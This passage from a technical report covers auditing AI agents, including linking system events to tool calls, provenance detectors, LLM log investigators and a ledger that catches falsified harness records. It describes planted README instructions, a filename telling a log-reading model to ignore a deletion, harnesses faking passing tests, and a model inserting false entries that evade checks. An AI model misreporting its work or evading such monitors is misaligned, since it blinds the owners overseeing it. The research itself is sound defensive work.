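Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, make the guessing harder because they often run inside the same harness process as that agent. In Zheng and colleagues' AgentCgroup measurements, sub-agents took up 17% of tool time with one of the two models. Wong and Chen's only test with a real agent framework, AutoGen, produced three agent-to-process links, all to the same process.

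Suppose sub-agents A and B share a harness. A calls `npm test`, and 100 milliseconds later B makes the same call. One of the test runs deletes a folder of sensor readings, and the owner wants to know which sub-agent started that run.

If both shells start between 100 and 200 milliseconds after A's call, AgentSight's signals can't separate them. The shells have the same parent and command, and both agents' replies fall within 500 milliseconds of either start. In a test with six sub-agents on a software project, AgentSight recorded 3,153 merged events and revealed that the sub-agents were delaying each other by locking files. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many events AgentSight assigned to the right sub-agent.

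ExecWeave's search for A's process ends when B makes its call at 100 milliseconds, so its result depends on small delays:

| A's shell starts | B's shell starts | Collector records | Link for A's call | Link for B's call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | Both | A's shell | B's shell |
| 120 ms | 150 ms | Both | None | None |
| 120 ms | 150 ms | A's shell only | None | A's shell (wrong) |

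If the collector misses nothing, ExecWeave handles this case better than AgentSight, since it either links both calls correctly or leaves them unlinked. When it leaves them unlinked, the owner still has no answer to their question.

Agent-Warden can't separate the sub-agents because all the threads of a process share one mark. AgentLoupe attaches its number to the thread that sends the prompt. If the harness runs both sub-agents on one thread, B's prompt could replace A's number before A's shell starts, though Bao and colleagues haven't tested this.

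*Quine* (2026) avoids the problem by running every agent as its own process and using the process number as the agent's identifier. Process ancestry would then separate A from B. The owner would have to switch to a harness with this design, and the log would also need to record start times, since Linux reuses process numbers.

### Passing an identifier to the process

A less drastic solution is for the harness to pass an identifier for the tool call to each process it starts. Distributed services already attach identifiers to requests that cross several machines. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* standardises the same method for processes on one machine, using environment variables. These are named values that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to its children.

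Claude Code already supports this. According to Anthropic's documentation, when tracing is on, every shell command inherits a `TRACEPARENT` variable that identifies the tool execution it belongs to. A sub-agent's tool calls appear in the trace under the call that started the sub-agent. A collector would only have to record the variable when each process starts. A and B would then have different identifiers, even if they ran the same command at the same moment.

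The default settings are not designed for auditing, least of all on a small board:

- Tracing is a beta feature and is off by default.
- The trace leaves out the details of each tool call unless the owner turns them on, so it may show that the shell tool ran but not the command.
- If Claude Code reaches its model through a custom address, as it might with a local model, it doesn't pass on the variable unless the owner changes another setting.
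- Anthropic says that if the telemetry server is unreachable, the agent keeps working and the trace data is lost without an error message.

Because of the last point, a disconnected board could end up with a system log full of identifiers and no record of the calls they refer to. Sending the traces to a server running on the board would avoid this, as long as the board had enough free memory.

The identifier is also easy to remove or change. A command can start a child with an empty environment or with another call's identifier. If the collector records the variable at every process start, an investigator can see when a child's value differs from its parent's, although some programs legitimately change it to add their own steps. Jobs that cron starts later don't inherit the variable, and when the harness reads a file itself, no new process starts that could carry it.

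A control group, or cgroup, is harder to escape. The kernel manages the processes in a cgroup together, normally to limit their memory or processor time. A new process joins its parent's group, stays there if the parent exits, and can't leave without permission to change groups. In AgentCgroup, Zheng and colleagues use a small shell wrapper to create a temporary group for each command. They use the groups to control resources and name them by process number and time, but the wrapper could name them by the tool call's identifier instead. An eBPF collector could then record the group with every event.

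This would separate A's test run from B's without relying on timing or text. It covers only calls that go through the shell wrapper, and it may not work inside every container. *TideSand* (2026) adapted AgentCgroup to its own system but used one group for the whole container, because it couldn't create a group for each call where its containers start commands.

With either method, the harness or its wrapper supplies the identifier, so a compromised harness could supply a false one. The kernel's record would still show which process read the key and which group that process was in. An owner would do well to keep ExecWeave's distinction between the two, treating the identifier as evidence from the harness and the system event as evidence from the collector.

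In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) put the identifiers entirely inside the agent's software. Their tool wraps the agent's Python functions and records each call with its place in the trace. They argue that monitoring from outside, as AgentSight does, gives only limited insight into how the agent's reasoning led to an action. This criticism is fair, but wrapped Python functions can't record which files a child process opened. The two approaches therefore work best together, with a shared identifier in both records.

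### The instruction behind the call

Even a perfect identifier can only trace a system event back to the tool call, not to why the agent made it. If the call was to delete a folder, the owner may also want to know whether the agent misunderstood the request or followed a hidden instruction in a README. The system events would be the same in either case, and the model's context contained both the request and the README.

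Searching for shared words finds only some of the links between what an agent read and what it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, in which pieces of a text reappear in a later action, from implicit influence, in which a text controls the decision without reappearing. If a README contains an address and the agent sends a file there, the match is easy to find. If the README contains an instruction to free up space whenever a build fails, and the agent runs `rm -r` on the sensor readings, the instruction and the command may have no words in common.

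The model's own explanation is weak evidence too. Wang and colleagues class it as "declared", meaning self-reported, and warn that a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. *Agent libOS* (2026) records the links from a model call through a tool to a system call, but makes no claim about what the model was responding to.

A stronger test is to run the step again without the suspect text. If the agent still deletes the folder when the README is removed from its input, the README probably didn't cause the deletion. *Agent libOS* describes how *AttriGuard* (2026) uses such replays to judge whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted content.

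One replay isn't enough, because an agent can behave very differently each time it runs the same task. In Zheng and colleagues' three runs of one task, the agent made different code changes and used different strategies each time. If the agent deletes the folder in 8 of 10 replays with the README and in 1 of 10 without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If it deletes the folder in 5 of 10 with the README and 3 of 10 without it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

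The replays must also run in a sandbox so that they don't delete anything real. They need the same model, which the provider may since have changed or withdrawn, and everything that was in the model's context at that moment, which the investigator has to get from captured model traffic or the harness's transcript.

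## Finding the relevant events in a large graph

A provenance graph is readable if an investigator with limited time can get a correct answer from it. We could test this directly by giving people a question and a graph, timing them and checking their answers. Researchers mostly count nodes and alarms instead, which roughly measures how much someone would have to read.

Provenance graphs can be very large. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) lists six test recordings from DARPA's staged attacks. The smallest graph has 111,394 nodes, of which 41 belong to an attack. The largest, from Engagement 5, has 3,111,378 nodes, of which 123 belong to an attack. Someone who looked at one node a second for eight hours a day would need 108 days to get through the largest graph.

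### Noticing a problem and answering a question

*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) treats detection and reconstruction as separate problems. Detection means noticing that something is wrong without being told, while reconstruction means working out what happened once somebody has asked. Both take a lot of human effort, but speed matters more for detection because an attack is much harder to contain hours after it began.

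Auditing an agent mostly means reconstructing what happened. If an owner finds that a folder of sensor readings is missing, they can start with the folder's path, search the log for deletions under it, find the process responsible and trace backward from there, without any machine learning. The trace may still run to thousands of events, as King's did, but the first few steps back from the deletion often matter most.

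Detection matters when the harm leaves no visible sign. An owner who has left an agent running for months may never think to ask whether it copied a private key. Fixed rules can cover some of these cases, for example by reporting any new program that reads `device.key` or any deletion outside the agent's working folder. But rules work only for problems somebody anticipated, so most recent research uses detectors that learn what is normal.

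### How a detector learns what is normal

Orthrus is a good example of such a detector. It works roughly as follows:

1. It builds a graph from a period of harmless activity.
2. It converts each node's text, such as a file path or command line, into a list of numbers. Similar text should get similar numbers.
3. It trains a neural network to predict the type of event that joins two nodes, using their text and their recent neighbours.
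4. For each new event, it computes the loss L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the type of event that actually occurred.
5. It flags nodes whose loss is higher than any in a second harmless recording.

Suppose a shell and `site.conf` interact, and the network assigns a probability of 90% to a read and 0.1% to a deletion. The loss is about 0.1 for a read and 6.9 for a deletion. If the highest loss in the second recording was 5, Orthrus flags only the deletion. It then divides the flagged nodes into two groups by score, reports the more abnormal group, and follows the graph outward from those nodes to reconstruct the attack.

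The network predicts the type of event between two nodes, given that they interacted. Programs usually read key files and seldom write to them. A shell's first read of `device.key` might therefore get a low score, even though the owner would want to know about it.

### Good scores on DARPA's recordings

Researchers have reported near-perfect results for many detectors on DARPA's data, partly because of how the nodes were labelled. Some researchers counted every node within two steps of an attack as malicious, and others counted every node active in the same batch of events. In the largest recording, the batch method labels 717,783 nodes as malicious, whereas Jiang and colleagues identified 123 by hand. A detector could score well under that method and still leave an analyst with hundreds of thousands of harmless nodes to read.

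*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) argues for judging detectors by the effort an analyst needs to interpret alerts, find the cause and dismiss false alarms. Under the stricter labels, even without its reconstruction step, Orthrus flagged at least one node from every attack in the six recordings, with fewer false positives than the five earlier detectors it was compared with. One correct node counts as a detection, which seems fair because an investigator can trace the rest of the attack from there.

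*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt eight detectors in one framework and found that a simple neural network, Velox, matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets. Velox predicts event types as Orthrus does, but it uses only the text of the two nodes an event connects and ignores their neighbours. It also needs much less time and memory.

Surprisingly, file paths, command lines and addresses are enough. The structure of the graph may add little to detection, or the test may be too easy. Bilot and Pasquier take the second possibility seriously because DARPA's recordings contain artificial background activity and rather conspicuous attacks. They also found that the same detector could give very different results when rerun with the same settings.

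### Results on real machines

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from customers of a large technology company's security services. In one real attack, the attacker used hacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. In another, the attacker began stealing information from a Windows machine before anyone installed a collector, so the training data contained part of the attack. In a third test, which had no attack, the detectors trained on one day of activity from a Windows machine and then monitored it for a week, with new programs, file names and addresses appearing every day.

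The first two columns of results give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious node higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Detector | AUC, mining | AUC, information theft | Harmless nodes flagged on the changing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39% | 42% | Over 23% |
| Flash | 54% | 49% | Over 23% |
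| Kairos | 56% | 48% | Under 12% |
| Orthrus | 64% | 54% | Under 1% |
| NodLink | 92% | 94% | Over 23% |

NodLink, which scores processes by features such as their command lines, was the only one that separated the attacks well, but in the mining case it also flagged 39,830 harmless processes. Orthrus flagged an average of nine malicious and nine harmless nodes, which would be far better for a busy analyst. But in a separate count in the same paper, it flagged six harmless nodes and no malicious ones. It also found none of the 16 malicious nodes in the theft, so an owner couldn't rely on it to alert them to an attack.

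Xiao and colleagues kept each detector's published settings, so tuning might have improved the scores. The data also came from a single company, which can't release it. Still, these results are probably a better guide to performance on ordinary machines than results from DARPA's recordings.

An owner also can't rely on a detector trained on someone else's machine. In a test with a staged attack, the average AUC fell from 87% to 60% when the training data came from a different Windows computer.

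### An agent that keeps changing its commands

None of these tests included an AI agent, so we can only infer how well the detectors would work on one. The results from the changing Windows machine, the closest comparison, suggest that they would struggle.

NodLink caught the miners because their encoded command lines were unusual. The same sensitivity to new names and arguments caused most of its false alarms on the changing machine. An agent writes new commands for each task, gives its scripts new names and installs programs that the board has never run. If the agent starts 2,000 processes a day and a detector wrongly flags 23% of them, the owner gets 460 false alarms a day.

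Training on a wider range of the agent's work could instead make attacks harder to detect. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on the other Windows computer, its normal activity included downloads and network connections, as did the attack, so the attack stood out less. If an agent routinely downloads scripts, deletes folders and uploads files, almost any harmful action would look normal.

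Xiao and colleagues also tried to filter out false alarms by grouping similar processes and dismissing any group of more than 20. This cut NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to 10%. The filter is risky for auditing agents, though, because if an agent ran the same destructive clean-up script 30 times, it could dismiss all 30 runs.

An agent that only reads a soil sensor and runs a pump is much more like a steady server, so a learned detector might work well for it. But a short list of the programs and addresses the agent is supposed to use might also work well.

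### How much there is to read

In the industry survey by Dong and colleagues, the most common targets were under 50 nodes per alarm and under 0.1 alarms per machine per day. They then measured three systems on several datasets, including recordings from more than 300 machines belonging to a security company's customers. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough daily reading load for each of those machines:

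| System | Nodes per alarm | Alarms per machine per day | Nodes to read per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry target | Under 50 | Under 0.1 | Under 5 |
| ProvDetector | 5 | 56.3 | About 280 |
| HOLMES | 81 | 12.1 | About 980 |
| UNICORN | 17,853 | 0.13 | About 2,300 |

ProvDetector easily meets the target for nodes but raises over 500 times as many alarms as the target allows. UNICORN comes close to the target for alarms, but each alarm contains the whole graph, which had 1.45 million nodes in DARPA's Trace recording.

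The owner of one board could probably handle more alarms than the industry target, perhaps one a day, if they could understand them. Managers in the survey said a new analyst needs one or two weeks of training to read most provenance graphs, and few owners will have had any of that training.

In the mining attack, NodLink flagged about 67,000 nodes, but they corresponded to only 433 distinct entities, because every run of the same program creates a new node. The results would be easier to review if a viewer showed one line per program, with the number of runs, and let the investigator open the line to see each run. This would suit agents that repeat the same test command dozens of times. AgentSight merges events for a similar purpose.

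### Language models as investigators

A language model can read log entries and explain them in plain language, which might spare the owner the training. Dai and colleagues built Ananke, which starts from an alert and works outward. It turns the events around a suspicious node into a time-ordered list, retrieves descriptions of similar steps in known attacks, and uses a model to identify which nodes look malicious. It then queues those nodes for the next round. When the queue is empty, the model writes a report.

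Across 15 attack scenarios with 4.3 million events, Ananke found 97.1% of the malicious events and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. An average scenario has nearly 290,000 events, so that rate could mean several hundred false alarms. On the three Linux scenarios, it found 90.0% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. An investigation took 1.9 hours and 247,600 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on average. Those tokens would cost about 50 cents at an assumed price of $2 per million.

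The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated four of the single-machine investigations:

| What the model received | Harmless events flagged | Hours | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything connected to the alert | 71.3% | 21.1 | 3,371,000 |
| Events near suspicious nodes | 36.2% | 12.2 | 1,112,000 |
| The same, plus descriptions of known attacks | 6.3% | 1.7 | 235,000 |
| The same, with the descriptions sorted by attack stage | 0.2% | 1.0 | 145,000 |

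Every version found at least 98.9% of the malicious events, so the hard part was clearing the harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from the library of known attacks. Nobody has built an equivalent library of agents' mistakes for Ananke, so an owner investigating a request the agent misunderstood might get results closer to the second row. But Ananke used models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and current models are much stronger.

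*An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (Ghosh, Klair and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto-Prov, which uses a language model to interpret a part of the graph after a detector has found it suspicious. Auto-Prov turns each edge into a sentence, then prompts the model to summarise the events and match them to standard attack tactics, such as gaining initial access. For most attacks, a majority of three other language models accepted the reasoning over 80% of the time.

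That score is weak evidence that the summaries are true, because the judges received a description of the tactic and the model's reasoning, but not the graph. A summary that named the wrong file could pass if its argument fitted the tactic. Replacing familiar names with random strings did not change the summaries much, which is more encouraging for agents because they often invent file names.

An agent also chooses much of the text in its log. It could create a file whose name is an instruction to the model reading the log to ignore the next deletion, either on its own initiative or by following instructions on a web page. Ghosh and colleagues did not study such attacks. An owner should therefore use the model's report to find the important events, then check them in the log itself. Someone who could never read the whole graph can still check ten events.

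### What can run on the board

Training a detector usually requires a more powerful computer than the edge host. Bilot and colleagues strongly recommend a graphics card with at least 20 GB of memory for their toolkit. Checking new events takes less computation. On a 40 GB graphics card, Flash checked a graph with over 600,000 nodes and edges in 4.33 seconds, not counting the time to build the graph. Velox may be light enough for a small board, but its published measurements come from servers. ProvIoT's daily check ran on a Raspberry Pi 4B, though it examined only the rarest paths.

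Running the language model locally would be slow. In Ananke, the model generates an average of about 132,000 tokens of reasoning and answers per case. At an assumed five tokens a second, a Raspberry Pi 5 would take over seven hours to generate them, plus the time to read the prompts. A model small enough to fit in the Pi's memory might make more mistakes, and it would still compete for that memory with the agent it was investigating.

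If the board has a connection, it can send the selected events to a hosted model. The prompts in an average case total roughly half a megabyte of text, which even a poor mobile link can carry. They may, however, reveal private file names and commands. Without a connection, the owner can still search the log by file name and run a backward trace on the board, which is enough to find out which process deleted a folder. For anything harder, the owner can copy the log to a laptop.

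## Checking an agent's own record against the operating system's

A harness's own files are largely in plain language and much easier to read than a provenance graph, so most owners will open them first. The files are already on the board and answer many everyday questions. But the harness that wrote them may have contributed to what went wrong.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps almost everything about an agent in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory:

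| Question | Where to look | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| How was the agent set up? | `openclaw.json` and its backups | The backups give only approximate settings for a past date |
| What did it know about its user? | `USER.md`, `MEMORY.md` and daily notes | These files change over time |
| What did it discuss, and which tools did it call? | Session transcripts | They contain only what OpenClaw recorded |
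| What did it do on a schedule? | `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs/` | Some jobs have transcripts of their own |
| What did its sub-agents do? | `subagents/runs.json` and their transcripts | By default, OpenClaw may remove the list entries after an hour |

When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw keeps the transcript and only renames it and removes it from the index. An investigator can also recover older versions of a file if the agent used its own tools to read or edit that file. The transcript may also contain reasoning and tool calls that the owner didn't see at the time, because with some models OpenClaw passes on only the final answer.

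The biggest gap is the model's context, since OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text the model received. It also has no reliable list of the tools available at a given moment. Repeating the request may not recover this information, because the agent can act differently each time. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, a request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes a change to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a list of things for the agent to check periodically.

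The runtime logs offer a limited cross-check. They include the start and end of each tool call, with the same identifier as the transcript, so a call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody edited the transcript. The check works only for recent calls, because OpenClaw deletes these logs after 24 hours. OpenClaw also writes both records, so comparing them can reveal that a person or an agent edited one afterwards, but not that the harness never recorded a call in either.

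### Records the agent has no tool to write

Some newer software separates the agent's account from the harness's. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer. The agent writes a notebook of its reasoning, while the application observes and logs the agent's actions. The agent has no tool for writing to that log, so it can't simply insert a flattering description of its work there.

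This is an improvement, but the log is stored in the project folder and the agent can run shell commands, so it could probably change the log with an ordinary command unless something else protects the file. The same application also still runs the agent and writes the log.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that links each claim in an agent's final answer to the commands and files behind it. In tests with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it used a copy of the transcript and hooks through which the harness reports each tool call. It relies on the transcript for the complete account because the hooks may miss some calls. *LEDGER* identifies files from the text of commands and outputs. If a script changes a file that neither mentions, the graph will presumably omit it, while a kernel collector would record the write.

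### One writer in all sixteen frameworks

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, looking for a record of an agent's run that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of them kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself.

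A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company reached the same overall result, but the human reviewers checked only other parts of the audit. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source isn't public, and OpenClaw wasn't among the 16 either.

To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to the log of aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence claiming that it had rerun every test and that they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the records were already false when aider wrote them. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed the false records in all 28.

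A harness can also produce a misleading record without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the rejected reply nor the request. It also rejects calls with arguments it doesn't recognise. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls. The saved records for 19 of those runs omitted a total of 37 calls, yet each record looked complete.

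Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to three language models and a panel of people:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

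Newer models may do better. But if a harness leaves out an entry and nothing else in the record refers to it, even a perfect reader couldn't detect the omission from the record alone.

### How the outside ledger works

For its main tests, the Hearsay study ran five coding harnesses on 14 software-repair tasks, twice per task. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from a standard benchmark. The study did 140 runs each with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which it initially tried on only three of the harnesses.

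The ledger collects information at the two points a harness can't avoid:

- **Model traffic:** a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, copies every request to the model and every reply.
- **The environment:** a tracer records each process that starts and each file that changes. The researchers later added each process's exit code.

A program splits the harness's record into units, each of which is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. It then compares these units with the ones in the ledger. A unit that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and one that appears only in the record was invented or changed.

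Some differences are innocent. For example, when a run ends straight after a command, the harness may record the output without ever sending it to the model. The program therefore needs a short list of exceptions for each record format, and a long enough list could hide real alterations. The strongest test fixed all the rules and exceptions before the runs took place:

| Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
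|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 5 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exceptions added later |
| GPT-5.5, rules fixed in advance | 3 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, same fixed rules | The other 2 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 64 consisted of 29 of 30 omissions, all 19 inventions and 16 of 17 changes. The program also reported missing messages in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped those calls. Finding no false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

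When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, the program flagged every one, so its rules were strict enough to catch at least this kind of mismatch.

In another test, a language model was given the rules and the ledger and told to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the original rule checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A one-line fix made after the first round of attempts caught all 50 in the second.

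### What each half of the ledger exposed

The 64 of 66 result came from model traffic, which a provenance graph doesn't contain, so it isn't evidence of what a graph would find.

Model traffic can't expose a false record if the harness gives the model the same false information. Dai and colleagues created this situation in another harness, mini-SWE-agent, by adding code that replaced a failed test's output with a passing result and changed its exit code to zero before either the model or the record received it. The false result then appeared in the model traffic too.

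The process records revealed the hidden failures because the tracer had recorded the test program's real exit code. The check compared that exit code with the one in the harness's record, and also looked for test runs recorded as successful even though their process had failed. In 11 of the 14 runs with the added code, there was a real failure to hide. The check flagged all 11 and none of 14 normal runs. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 76%.

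A provenance graph can supply this second half of the ledger if the collector records exit codes. Tracing data from one file to another doesn't require them, so a collector built for that purpose might leave them out. The researchers took exit codes from `strace`, a Linux tool that uses the slow `ptrace` method, but an eBPF collector could record the same codes when processes exit.

The study didn't test a system log on its own against the full range of false records. Judging by what each source contains, the results would probably look like this:

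| What the harness's record gets wrong | Model traffic | System log |
|---|---|---|
| It omits a call that started a shell | The call is in the model's reply | A shell starts with no matching call |
| It omits a call that the harness refused | The call is in the model's reply | Nothing, because no process started |
| It adds a message that the model never wrote | No such reply exists | Nothing |
| It reports a failed test as passed, to the model as well | The same false result | A non-zero exit code |
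| It changes the names in a folder listing | The original listing, if the model received it | `ls` ran, but its output is missing |

The first row depends on matching processes to tool calls, which is uncertain unless the harness passes an identifier. Even so, the system log alone is nearly enough for an owner who mainly wants to know which files and servers the agent used. Finding out why the agent used them also requires the messages.

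### Limits of the Hearsay tests

No run lasted longer than seven minutes. An agent that works for months accumulates memory files, summarises old context and receives messages through several channels, and any of these could add harmless differences that the fixed exceptions don't cover. All the harnesses were for coding, and the runs took place in a software sandbox, so it's unclear how well the approach would work on a small board.

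The overhead looks modest. The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's record. As the researchers stored it, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their entire record at every step and the ledger kept each version.

The confinement used in the GPT-5.5 runs is harder to copy. The harness had no network connection except through the proxy, so it couldn't contact a model without leaving a record. In the equipment report example, the agent needs to download a script from one server, and its report goes to another. If the harness can reach the wider internet directly, it can also reach a model without going through the proxy. A system log would help because it would show a connection to an unexpected address.

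The study also assumes that the operator, the person or company that runs the ledger, is honest. The researchers partly tested this by comparing the ledger with copies of the calls stored by the model's provider. The provider had copies of all 708 calls from the three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An agent with a local model has no provider to supply such copies, and on a home board the operator is usually the owner.

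### Why an unaltered log can't prove that nothing is missing

The hash chain that verified 28 false records illustrates a more general point, for which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a proof. Before an auditor can check a claim about an agent, somebody has to specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so an auditor can't check it.

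An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if the records show that they captured every relevant action and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should say which record is missing.

The proof that an agent's own log can never support such a claim has five steps:

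1. The auditor decides from the records alone, so two histories that leave identical records must get the same verdict.
2. Suppose the claim is true in one of those histories and false in the other. "Supported" would be wrong in the second, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".
3. The agent, or the team that runs it, can leave an action out of its own log.
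4. For every history in which the claim is true, there is therefore another with one extra forbidden action and exactly the same log.
5. Signatures and hash chains cover only the entries that exist, so they verify in both histories.

Storing the latest hash with a third party doesn't help, because that hash covers the same entries.

The logic is hard to fault, but the conclusion depends on requiring the verdict to be right in every history that could have happened, however unlikely. If an auditor has read the harness's source code and knows that this exact version was running, a secret omission may be very improbable, and the log would then be good evidence, though not proof. There is still reason for caution, because an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a popular harness, failed to record 9% of its model's tool calls.

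Zhao also assumes that the audited party never records an action it didn't take. The five steps don't need this assumption, but an auditor relies on it when using the agent's own entry as evidence that something happened. The assumption is fair for an entry that makes the agent look bad, but poor for one such as "ran the nightly backup", which a faulty or dishonest harness might record without running the backup.

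To support a claim that a person approved every deletion, an auditor needs an independent party's record of what the person approved, including which folder. The system log can show the deletions but not the approvals, and the harness's own note that the user clicked "yes" comes from the party being audited.

### Two claims about files

If a customer asks the owner to show that the agent never read `device.key`, the owner first needs to specify the period and what counts as reading. The claim "No process belonging to the agent read `device.key` in March" could be true even if the agent read a copy of the key under another name. If the owner cares about the key's contents, the claim should cover copies too, and checking it requires a forward trace from the key to find them.

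The harness's transcript can't prove that the agent never read the key that month, even if it's signed and unaltered. A complete system log can, most simply when no process read the key all month, because the owner then doesn't need to work out which processes belonged to the agent. If a backup program read the key, the owner has to identify the agent's processes and show that the agent didn't start that program or read the backup.

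The claim that the agent deleted this file is much easier to establish, because one reliable record of the deletion can support it even if the log has gaps.

| Claim | Harness's transcript only | System log with gaps | Complete, protected system log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never read `device.key` | Contradicted if it contains a read; otherwise undecidable | Contradicted if it contains a read by the agent; otherwise undecidable | Supported or contradicted |
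| The agent deleted `report.txt` | Supported if it contains the deletion; otherwise undecidable | Supported if it contains the deletion by the agent; otherwise usually undecidable | Supported or contradicted |

The first column assumes that the transcript's entries are genuine, and the last assumes that the owner can tell which processes were the agent's. The word "usually" is there because the log might show an unrelated program deleting the file, which would normally contradict the claim because a file can't be deleted again unless it is first recreated.

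Comparing the two records is most useful when they disagree. If the system log contains a deletion that the transcript doesn't, the harness may have left a call out of the transcript, or a script may have deleted the file without its name appearing in any call. If the transcript contains a deletion that the system log doesn't, either the collector lost the event or the command never ran. Checking whether the file still exists may show which happened.

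All this depends on the system log being independent. In Zhao's model, an independent writer is one that the audited party can't control and whose records it can't change. If the agent has administrator rights, a collector on the same board is not independent, and the five-step argument applies to the system log as well as the transcript.

Whether a record counts as independent also depends on who is checking. A protected system log gives an owner a record that is independent of the agent. A customer checking the owner needs a record from somebody else, such as the company whose server received the upload, because the agent, the harness and the collector all belong to the owner.

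Even an outside record may not show who acted. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. Whether the agent sent the fourth is undecidable, because a person could also have used the account. Giving the agent its own account would remove much of this doubt.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

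The EU's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, which Annex III of the Act lists, and AI built into certain products covered by EU safety law, which Annex I lists. Three provisions deal with logs:

| Provision | Who or what it applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
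| Article 12 | The system itself | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers, who develop a system or put it on the market | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use a system under their own authority | Keep the logs for at least six months |

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. Certain biometric systems must also record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

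SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) reproduces the six-month rule for providers, which applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, sets a different requirement. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, includes the rule for deployers.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

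These duties probably wouldn't apply to most of the agents in this report's examples anyway. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone whose agent waters their plants at home has no duty to keep its logs. That exclusion wouldn't cover an office that used the same board to run an agent that screens job applicants.

### Standards still in draft

The Act leaves the technical details to standards, and the main ones on logging aren't finished:

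- **ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard for logging in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Zhao reports that it has been at the final-draft stage numbered 50.20 since 28 August 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.
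- **prEN 18229-1** is a separate European standard on logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that it went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.
- **The AI Identity Management System draft**, known as AIMS, comes from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its first working-group version appeared in September 2026.

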